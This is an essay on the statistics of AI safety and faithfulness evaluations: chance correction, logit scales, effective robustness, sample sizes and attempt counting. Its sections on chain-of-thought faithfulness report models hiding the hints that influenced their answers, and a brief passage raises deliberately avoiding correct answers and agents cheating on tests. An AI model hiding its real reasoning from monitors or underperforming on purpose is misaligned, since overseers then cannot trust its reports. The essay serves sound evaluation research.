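| | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option test | 80% | 70% | A |
| Ten-option test | 50% | 62% | B |
| Mean of raw scores | 65% | 66% | B |
| Two-option test, corrected | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
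| Ten-option test, corrected | 0.44 | 0.58 | B |
| Mean of corrected scores | 0.52 | 0.49 | A |

Subtracting the chance level doesn't affect this comparison, because it lowers both models' scores on each test by the same amount. The division changes which model comes out ahead. A point on the two-option test is divided by 0.5 and a point on the ten-option test by 0.9, so a point on the two-option test counts 1.8 times as much. A's 10-point lead on that test now outweighs its 12-point deficit on the ten-option test.

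There is a good argument for the extra weight, since guessing squeezes the whole range from ignorance to mastery into 50 points on a two-option test. But it also magnifies sampling noise by the same factor, and the number of options has nothing to do with how much a test matters for safety. (Other ways of rescaling scores before averaging them raise similar problems.)

### A dispute over faithful reasoning

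Guessing had a larger effect on an early finding about whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it produces before its final answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. To compare models of different sizes, they measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, which takes less computation and correlated closely with the results of the first two tests. If the answer stays the same, they argued, the reasoning may have been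 written to fit a conclusion the model had already reached.

Lanham and colleagues applied this measure to models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. As model size increased, the rate of unchanged answers first fell and then rose. On six of the eight tasks, the rate was lowest at 13 billion parameters, so the reasoning seemed most faithful at that size. They concluded that only models of a certain capability level, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

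The left arm of the V has a less interesting explanation. A weak model that always picks option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, whatever the reasoning contains. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, adjusted for this by asking each question again without reasoning, but with the options shuffled:

- *U*, the original measure, is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.
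- *N* is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the options are shuffled, both times without reasoning.
- Normalized unfaithfulness is *U*/*N*.

They tested three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 and the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). On the original measure, Pythia DPO's unfaithfulness followed a V-shaped curve as model size increased, like the one Lanham and colleagues had found, but its lowest point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Normalization largely flattened this curve. Llama 2's unfaithfulness still rose with size after normalization, while the FLAN-T5 models showed no particular trend on their own.

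Bentham and colleagues also shuffled the answer options between the run without reasoning and the run with it. Their results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, show the problem clearly.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, original order | Same answer, options shuffled between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 22.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 25.5% | 90.9% | 26.5% |
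| Pythia DPO 1.4B | 28.6% | 31.8% | 27.0% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 24.4% | 34.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.8% | 75.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.1% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |

With the answer options in their original order, the smallest Pythia model looks less faithful than the largest Llama. When the options are shuffled, the Pythia model's agreement falls to the 25% expected from chance, and the ranking reverses. None of the Pythia models could do the task, so their V came from how they picked letters. Subtracting a standard 25% would not have removed it, because 100% agreement stays at 100% after chance correction. An evaluator has to measure how a particular model picks answers when it can't do the task, because the number of options doesn't determine this.

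The normalized measure, however, was strongly correlated with accuracy. Across models and tasks, a straight line relating the two explained 74% of the variance (*R*²), compared with 2.5% for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues doubted that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is very informative about faithfulness, and cautioned against using the rate of changed answers at all.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because two correct answers to the same question always match. A model that is right on a share *p* of questions without reasoning and *q* with it must therefore give matching answers on at least *p* + *q* − 1 of them. The 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues studied in most detail scored 96% on ARC-Easy both with and without reasoning, so at least 92% of its answers had to match. The denominator *N* also depends on ability. A capable model chooses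 an option by its content, and the right answer keeps its letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time. A perfect model would therefore get a normalized score of about 4, while a model that always picks the same letter would get 1.

One fair defense of the original measure is that a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the reasoning. On that reading, the measure shows how much a model needs its reasoning on a given task, not how honestly the reasoning describes what the model did. The right arm of the V is then reasonably well supported. In the original option order, Llama 2's rate of unchanged answers was higher at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion on five of the eight benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems with free-form answers, which a model is unlikely to match by luck, and there the rate of unchanged answers simply rose with size.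 They left out the two smallest models, which did not reliably reply with a whole number, so the addition results can't show what happens on the left arm.

### How later studies handle random changes

Many later studies avoid the problem by planting a hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known of these, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. That study used six types of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young applied the same six types to 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

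A model may switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to admit. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, estimated that models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or sensitivity to the prompt. They therefore used hints that caused more switches than that, typically 10% to 30% for the reasoning models.

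That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers switch to the hinted option when a hint is added, random switching affects 5% of answers, and a third of the random switches happen to land on that option. About 1.7 of the 10 points then have nothing to do with the hint, and a model that admitted every real influence would score only 83%. An observed rate of 50% should therefore be corrected to 60%. If 30% of another model's answers switched to the hinted option, correcting for the same noise would raise an observed 55% only to 58%. The first model looks less faithful than the second before the correction but more faithful after it. The correction matters most for models that hints rarely sway, so omitting it penalizes models for resisting misleading hints, which is a good quality.

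Other studies change the questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, always hints at a wrong answer, and makes the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) evaluates only cases where the answers with and without reasoning agree, to keep gains in accuracy out of the faithfulness score. Lanham and colleagues' measure would have counted those same cases as unfaithful.

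Some researchers track the probability a model gives to its answer, which can shift even when the answer doesn't change. The result can then depend on the scale used to measure the shift. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares languages with more and less training data, and one of its trends for knowledge questions is statistically significant only when the shift is measured in logarithms. *CASE* (2026) still uses the older approach for one of its measures, the raw share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning.

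*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. Models tracked four letters through a series of swaps between four boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but valid one and checked whether the model continued from it. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds only 4.2% of the time. The answer followed the altered step 18% of the time for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model and nearly 100% of the time for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. This trend is the opposite of the one in the right arm of the V. The findings are compatible because the capable models in Xin's study could not solve problems with four or more swaps without writing out the steps, whereas the larger models in the earlier work could often answer without reasoning.

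Accuracy remains hard to separate from faithfulness even when guessing is nearly impossible. Across 25 models, the rate of following an altered step correlated at 0.99 with the rate of tracking the boxes correctly. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the alteration, and still found that larger models followed it more often. This control helps, but a weak model can get the early steps right and still make a mistake later. After an alteration, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model returned to the true sequence in only 3% of all cases and produced a sequence that was neither the true nor the altered one in 55%. Most of its failures to follow the alteration look like losing track of the boxes rather than working independently of the written steps.

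### Do larger models lose more when the wording changes?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in test questions with synonyms and measured how far 23 models' scores fell. On MMLU, larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. They interpret this as evidence that larger models can be more fragile. But the smallest models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so their scores may have had less room to fall.

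For the 17 open-weight models, whose sizes are known, the published scores reproduce the correlation of 0.84. Any corrected comparison has to leave out two of them, Llama 3.2 1B (which started at 25.7%) and Gemma 3 270M (which started at 13.3%). Among the other 15, the correlation depends heavily on the choice of divisor.

| Measure of loss on MMLU | Correlation with log size, 15 models |
|---|---|
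| Points lost | +0.73 |
| Points lost, divided by starting score | +0.18 |
| Points lost, divided by starting score minus 25 | −0.74 |

So larger models lost more points but a smaller share of their score above chance. The middle figure depends heavily on Gemma 3 1B, the weakest remaining model. Without that model, it becomes −0.38, while the other two figures keep their signs, at +0.64 and −0.79.

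One reason to prefer the last measure here is that if new wording destroys the same share of every model's knowledge and the model guesses instead, the points lost will be proportional to the starting score minus 25. The Gemma 3 family fits this pattern well. Losing 18% of the score above chance would lower the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 2.5 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 9.3, and the actual drops were 2.7 and 9.5.

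| Model | Starting score | Points lost | Share of starting score | Share of score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 11.0% | 15.5% |

The re-scoring shows that the MMLU result alone is not evidence that larger models are more fragile. Kostić and colleagues' other two tests also count against that claim. Models extract answers from a passage in one and write free-form answers to clinical questions in the other, so neither test has a meaningful guessing level, and larger models lost less on both (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). However, the re-scoring does not establish that size makes models robust. The corrected losses fall clearly with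 size in the Qwen and Llama pairs but are nearly flat within the Gemma family, and the fifteen models come from a handful of developers, so they are not independent observations.

### Scores below chance, refusals and open-ended tests

Chance correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer. In the version of TruthfulQA that Bentham and colleagues used, the correct option was always A. Pythia DPO 70M scored 100% on it without reasoning, and chance correction would leave that score at 100%. When the researchers shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%.

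A model can also score below chance by avoiding the right option. On the "none of the others" questions in English MMLU, six of the 16 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this option is seldom correct in the exams models learn from, so a model relying on association would avoid it. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, a relative drop of 139% after correcting for guessing. This percentage isn't meaningful as a loss of knowledge, because a model can't lose more than 100% of what it knows. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, and that assumption fails here.

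Corrected relative drops are also unreliable when the starting score is just above chance. Llama 3.2 1B started only 0.7 points above chance in the synonym test and lost 0.9 points, so its corrected relative drop is about 129%. A small error in the starting score could double that figure or make it negative. Setting every negative corrected score to zero would hide the difference between a model that guesses and one that is reliably wrong. Reporting the raw scores and the drop in points is better when either score is near or below chance.

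Refusals and unusable answers need separate treatment. In Xin's test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.2% on problems with at least four swaps when it had to answer directly, well below the 4.2% expected from guessing. It gave no readable answer to 54% of the problems with an altered step, so formatting is a likely cause. A correction that assumes guessing subtracts points that such a model never gained by guessing. If model A can solve 60% of the questions on a four-option test and declines the rest, while model B can solve 50% and guesses the rest, B scores higher both before the correction (62.5% to 60%) and after it (50% to 47%), even though A can solve more of the questions.

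An old examiners' rule handles this better. With *M* options, it subtracts 1/(*M* − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. If a model answers every question, this gives the same result as the chance-corrected score. Here it gives A 60% and B 50%, the shares of questions they can answer without guessing. The rule only works if the evaluator records refusals separately from wrong answers. That record matters even more on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score is meant to be reassuring. Random guessing would score 25% on average, so a score of 5% probably means that the model refused or deliberately avoided the right answers, and it doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge the model has.

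Most jailbreak tests are open-ended, so there is no score that a model would get by guessing. A model that refuses everything gets a safe rate of 100% and one that complies with everything may get close to 0%, but neither is guessing. Subtracting 25% or 50% from a safe rate would therefore be arbitrary. Chance correction is appropriate for safety tests with fixed options, such as choosing the less harmful of two replies, where a coin toss would score 50%.

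Open-ended tests are still subject to judging errors, as in the AILuminate jailbreak results. If the judge flags a share *f* of acceptable answers as violations and misses a share *m* of real violations, the true violation rate is (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*). Chance correction is the special case in which *f* is the chance level and *m* is zero. Evaluators can calculate the chance level by counting answer options, but they have to estimate a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones, preferably for each model and each type of attack.

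## Scores near the ceiling, logit scales and effective robustness

A test's maximum score limits how much improvement the test can show in strong models, while guessing raises the scores of weak ones. A model that answers 98% of requests safely can gain at most two percentage points, however much safer it becomes. When many models score near the maximum, the test barely distinguishes them. Researchers call this a ceiling effect and describe the test as saturated.

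The usual way to undo the compression is to convert each safe rate *p* into its logit, or log-odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A safe rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and the logit scale has no upper or lower limit. Anyone who compares drops in logits assumes that equal changes in log-odds are equal changes in safety. On that assumption, an attack that lowers every model's logit by one makes them all less safe by the same amount, even though their safe rates fall by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on their starting rates.

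| Normal safe rate | Logit | Safe rate after losing one unit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 76.8% | 13.2 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 99.7% | 0.2 |

Switching to logits can change which model looks more robust. Suppose a jailbreak lowers model A's rate of safe answers from 98% to 96% and model B's from 80% to 72%. A loses fewer points (2 against 8) and a smaller proportion of its score (2% against 10%). But A's log-odds fall by 0.71 and B's by only 0.44, so B is more robust on the logit scale. This is mainly because A's unsafe answers doubled, while B's rose by 40%.

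### How far to trust the logit

We can't tell from the scores alone whether the logit is the right scale. Statisticians also use the probit, which converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. The two scales are similar in the middle of the range but stretch rates near 100% by different amounts. If A had fallen from 98% to 96.5%, it would have lost more than B in logits (0.58 against 0.44) but less in probits (0.24 against 0.26).

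Even if the logit scale correctly measures the change on each prompt, it may distort the change in the average score. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and an attack lowers every model's log-odds by one unit on every prompt. A model that starts at 88% on the easy prompts and 12% on the hard ones falls from 50% to 38.9% overall, a loss of 0.45 in the logit of its overall score. A model that starts at 99.8% on the easy prompts and 88% on the hard ones falls from 93.9% to 86.2%, a loss of 0.90. The safer model appears to have lost twice as much, even though the attack was equally strong against both.

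The right scale also depends on how the attack works. If an attack turns one in five safe answers unsafe, as in the earlier example based on Sheps's reasoning, a model at 98% falls to 78.4% and one at 80% falls to 64%. Both lose 20% of their original score, but the log-odds fall by 2.60 for the first model and 0.81 for the second.

Perfect scores cause a further problem because the logit of 100% is infinite. To avoid this, analysts often add a small number to the counts of safe and unsafe answers. For a model with 400 safe answers out of 400, adding 0.5 to each count gives a logit of 6.7, and adding 1 gives 6.0. This arbitrary choice changes the logit by 0.7, almost as much as model A's entire loss in the jailbreak example.

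I would use the logit scale to check comparisons near the ceiling, where percentage-point differences probably understate the gap between models. If a conclusion holds only on the logit scale, I would want an independent reason to think the logit curve is right before accepting it.

### A test for drops that no rescaling can reverse

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of curve. Let A's score fall from *a*₁ to *a*₂ and B's from *b*₁ to *b*₂, and let *f* be any increasing transformation, applied to all four scores. A's drop minus B's drop is

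[*f*(*a*₁) − *f*(*a*₂)] − [*f*(*b*₁) − *f*(*b*₂)] = [*f*(*a*₁) − *f*(*b*₁)] + [*f*(*b*₂) − *f*(*a*₂)].

The first bracket on the right is zero or more if A starts at least as high as B, and the second is zero or more if A ends at least as low as B. When both are true and the models' scores differ at the start or the end, the sum is positive, so A has the larger drop on every scale.

If A starts and ends higher than B and both scores fall, a transformation of the scale can make either drop larger. Only A's drop covers the range from A's starting score down to B's starting score or A's final score, whichever is higher. Expanding this range enough makes A's drop larger. Only B's drop covers the range from B's final score up to B's starting score or A's final score, whichever is lower, and expanding that range enough makes B's drop larger. In the jailbreak example, these ranges are 96% to 98%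 and 72% to 80%. Both scores must fall because if A stayed at 98%, its drop would be zero on every scale.

The relative drop, the failure ratio and the odds ratio each rank models the same way as a difference on some increasing scale, so a comparison that passes this test gives the same result on all of them. However, a comparison can give the same result on all of them without passing the test. In the earlier example, where B fell from 60% to 52%, all four measures favoured B once A had lost more than 12 of its 90 points. Some rescaling could still reverse that result unless A lost at least 38 points, which would bring it down to B's final score or below.

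Several of the published comparisons described earlier fail the test. In one, GPT-OSS 120B scored higher than Qwen 3 32B both before and after Xu and colleagues altered the mathematics problems, so we can't tell from the scores alone which model lost more. A comparison on Sánchez Salido and colleagues' version of MMLU passes. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher than Llama 2 7B and ended lower, so it lost more on any scale.

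We can decide more cases if we make the modest assumption that a point near the ceiling represents more safety than a point lower down. If the higher-scoring model then loses at least as many points as the other, it also loses more safety. In the example where A fell from 90% to 80% and B from 60% to 52%, B is therefore more robust. The assumption doesn't decide the example where A fell from 98% to 96%, because the ceiling might explain why A lost so few points.

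### Removable interactions

Psychologists worked out these rules for memory experiments like the one on forgetting described earlier. They call a difference between two differences an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that if we know only that the response rate rises with the underlying quantity, we can interpret an interaction only when it crosses over. For AI models, this means that either the two models swap places between conditions or the attack makes one model safer and the other less safe. Loftus also gave the rule for curves that flatten towards the top. An S-shaped curve flattens at the bottom too, so the rule doesn't apply across its whole range, but with logits it works if all the scores are above 50%.

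Psychologists now call an interaction removable if some rescaling can make it disappear. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) checked whether their field knew about the problem. They examined 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks, and none mentioned it. They also gave 100 students and academics a questionnaire describing three invented experiments, and only four people recognized the removable interaction. Finally, they classified all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and judged that rescaling could not remove only four of them. The sample covers one journal in one year, and they had to classify 31 of the interactions by eye, but the problem was clearly common there.

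Wagenmakers and colleagues classify cases in which one group doesn't change at all as borderline, partly because a test can't detect small changes at the ceiling. Saturated safety tests can have the same problem. A model that scores 100% with and without a jailbreak formally passes the test above, but harder prompts might reveal a large loss.

Two models may also appear to swap places because of sampling error. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) offers a statistical procedure for testing whether an interaction is removable.

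### Effective robustness

Another way to handle different starting scores is to ask how far models with a given starting score usually fall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed this approach for programs that label photographs. In their example, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the harder images, but they want to call the first more robust. Their measure, effective robustness, takes four steps:

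1. Test a set of baseline models, which nobody has specially trained for robustness, in both conditions.
2. Convert the scores to logits and fit a straight line that predicts the harder score from the normal one.
3. Use the line to predict the harder score of the model in question, and convert the prediction back to a percentage.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual harder score.

Suppose the baseline models in a jailbreak test follow the line

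logit(harder) = 0.8 × logit(normal) − 0.3.

| | Model A | Model B | Further above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 98% | 80% | |
| Predicted harder score | 94.3% | 69.2% | |
| Actual harder score | 96% | 72% | |
| Effective robustness | +1.7 points | +2.8 points | B |
| Same gap in log-odds | +0.36 | +0.14 | A |

Both models do better than the line predicts, but B has the larger advantage in points and A in log-odds. Taori and colleagues fit the line in log-odds but measure the distance from it in points, which again shrinks distances near the ceiling.

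They tested 204 models trained to recognize images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used the 78 standard ones as the baseline. The line explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure (an *r*² of 1.00). The fit was close for two other sets of images (0.95 each) and looser for a fourth (0.83).

Logits and probits give a somewhat better straight-line fit than raw percentages. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports an *R*² of 0.98 on linear axes and 1.0 on either transformed scale, for both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, a test with ten kinds of object. But *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fits raw percentages for 66 ImageNet models with two joined straight lines and gets 0.997, almost identical to the probit result. *Empirical Study on Optimizer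 Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) finds that probit plots do not necessarily show a straight line on several other image tests. A good fit shows only that the logit helps to predict one score from another, not that equal steps in the logit are equal changes in robustness.

The way testers choose the harder cases can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Jailbreak tests built from prompts that defeated a particular model could produce a similar bend, and a single straight line would then predict scores poorly for models on both sides of it.

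High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a good score either. On one test using video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 models with this training scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the harder frames than the one without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in the harder score, which they call relative robustness. A safety evaluator should do the same, because a developer could raise a model's effective robustness by making it less safe in both conditions.

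*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports a less artificial version of this problem. Models already trained on large image collections rose well above the line partway through further training on a specific task, then fell back towards it. Their scores on both the normal and harder tests kept improving as their effective robustness shrank, so stopping early to preserve that robustness would have produced a worse model.

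### Changing the reference test

The baseline depends on which test supplies the "normal" score. This matters for CLIP-like models, which learn from captioned images and can label photographs without training on ImageNet. Early studies used ImageNet as the reference and credited these models with unusually high effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared standard ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. They used ImageNetV2 as the harder test for both. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

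A model tends to score worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low score on the harder test, so the model easily beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted the score on the harder test from both reference tests at once, again in logits. The table gives average effective robustness over four harder tests. Each row comes from a separate comparison with ImageNet models.

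| Models' training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Two reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| LAION, another captioned collection | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |

The predictions also improved. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the *R*² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. This is good evidence that much of the apparent advantage came from the choice of reference. The CLIP models could still have done well on the harder tests, but their two normal scores largely predicted those results.

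The method is harder to apply to language models. Andreassen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found a similar linear trend for question-answering models, but Shi and colleagues' version requires full knowledge of the training data, which companies often keep private. The same distortion could easily arise in safety tests. If one developer has trained its model on the plain harmful requests in a public benchmark, the model's normal safe rate will be high, so the line will predict a high safe rate under attack, and the model may look fragile. A rival model that was not trained on the benchmark could look robust with the same safe rate under attack.

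### Telling 99% from 99.9%

Near the ceiling, the number of test cases matters as much as the scale. With 400 prompts per condition, model A's fall from 98% to 96% is a rise from 8 to 16 unsafe answers. If the judge had found 11 unsafe answers in the normal condition instead of 8, A's log-odds would have fallen by 0.39. That is less than B's 0.44, so judging three answers differently would have reversed the verdict.

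Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is only 22.6%, and with the 400-prompt HarmBench it is 18.7%.

Telling a 99% safe model from a 99.9% safe one takes about 1,060 prompts per model by the same formula. The gap is wider here, and the evaluator would expect about eleven failures from the first model and one from the second. Telling 99.9% from 99.99% takes about ten times as many prompts.

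These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of acceptable answers, the number of prompts needed to tell 99% from 99.9% rises from about 1,060 to 3,000.

### What zero failures permits one to say

A model with a true failure rate of *p* passes all *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*. Kaur calculates that the limit is 0.57% after zero failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% after zero in 2,100. An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

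Two models with perfect scores may be far from equally safe. A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts has about a one-in-five chance of passing all 520 test prompts, so it could tie with a model that fails a hundred times less often.

These limits also assume that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 274 independent prompts. Even after this correction, the limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts look quite unlike ordinary chatbot conversations, though they may be closer to real attacks.

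Clean results can still help distinguish between relatively high failure rates. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, zero failures in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. If the rate is either about 1.4 in 100,000 or half that, even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds by a factor of only two. Kaur argues that evaluators of such rare harms should rely on other kinds of evidence.

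A red-team campaign, a sustained attempt to make a model misbehave, can provide some of this evidence. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a model multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. A campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence, however high its success rate. Estimating these success rates is difficult because it requires testing the campaign on models already known to be acceptable or unsafe.

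### Item response models and saturated safety tests

Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to recover differences that the ceiling hides. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted one to each of six safety tests. It assumes that

probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's level of safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Log-odds therefore rise in a straight line with *θ* on each prompt, and prompts can differ in difficulty, which avoids the problem of taking the logit of a total score.

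The ceiling was severe on one of the tests, Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 95%. The fitted safety levels of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% can look similar but differ by nearly five units of fitted safety. On HarmBench, 19 of 77 models scored between 95% and 100% and were also widely spread. Three of the six tests had no model above 95%, so saturation was far from universal. (It also affects some of the tests inside HELM Safety.)

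Ordinary logits already put safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% about 3.8 units apart, so the wide spread is less surprising than it may seem. On every test, the fitted levels ranked the models almost exactly as their safe rates did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. The item response model mainly changes the distances between models, and those distances depend on the assumed curve.

Distances on the logit scale are also least certain near the ceiling. On the 1,000 prompts of Anthropic Red Team, safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe answers and one. That difference is too large to be luck, but a second unsafe answer from the better model would lower its logit by 0.69, while a forty-fourth from the other would lower its logit by only 0.02. A ranking among models with one, two or three unsafe answers is mostly noise on any scale. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that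 the fitted difficulties depend on which models they tested, and that safety may not be a single trait.

Their main aim was to test models with fewer prompts by choosing those that best separate the models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts chosen separately for each model produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 prompts. When they built fixed subsets, they discarded prompts on which nearly all models behaved alike. This is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't help measure how often a model fails. Even if the six prompts were a random sample, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is probably below 39%.

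## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

A failure rate is one count divided by another, and evaluators choose both. If testers send each harmful request to a model many times, they can report the share of answers that were harmful or the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. If an AI agent cheats in some runs of a test, they can divide the number of cheating runs by the number of all runs or of successful runs only. These choices can change which model looks safer even when the judge makes no mistakes.

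### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models, repeating each request 100 times. Model A gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, whatever the request. Model B answers 50 of the requests harmfully 60% of the time and never answers the other 950 harmfully. Overall, 2% of A's answers and 3% of B's are harmful. But A gives at least one harmful answer to about 867 of the requests, and B to only 50.

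With *k* attempts per request, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98ᵏ for A and 0.05 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ) for B.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | A |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.2% | A |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.7% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% | B |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5.0% | B |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a request counts only if every attempt succeeds. With three attempts, A's rate is 0.0008% and B's is 1.1%. A looks safer under this rule no matter how many attempts the testers make.

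The right rate depends on who is asking and what they want. If ordinary users ask each question once, the expected number of harmful answers per thousand questions is 20 from A and 30 from B. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request, and can retry freely, is far more likely to get it from A. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can spread the attempts over many requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats this as a separate case, in which only the average failure probability matters. With 100 attempts on random requests, this attacker has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from A and a 95% chance from B, so A is again safer.

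When attackers retry a single request, the result depends on how failures are spread across requests as well as on the average failure rate. Repeated failures on the same request count only once, so for a given one-attempt rate, the many-attempt rate is highest when every request is equally likely to fail. The same paper describes the spread with a beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities. If every request has a 2% chance of failing, the rate after 100 attempts is 87%. If the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49, which also averages 2%, the rate is 67%. With parameters 0.1 and 4.9, which keep the same average but concentrate the failures on fewer requests, it is 27%.

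Some comparisons don't depend on the number of attempts. If one model has no more requests than the other above a given failure probability, whatever that probability is, it can't have the higher rate at any *k*. Neither model A nor model B meets this condition, because B has more requests with a failure probability above 10% (50 against none) and A has more above 1% (1,000 against 50).

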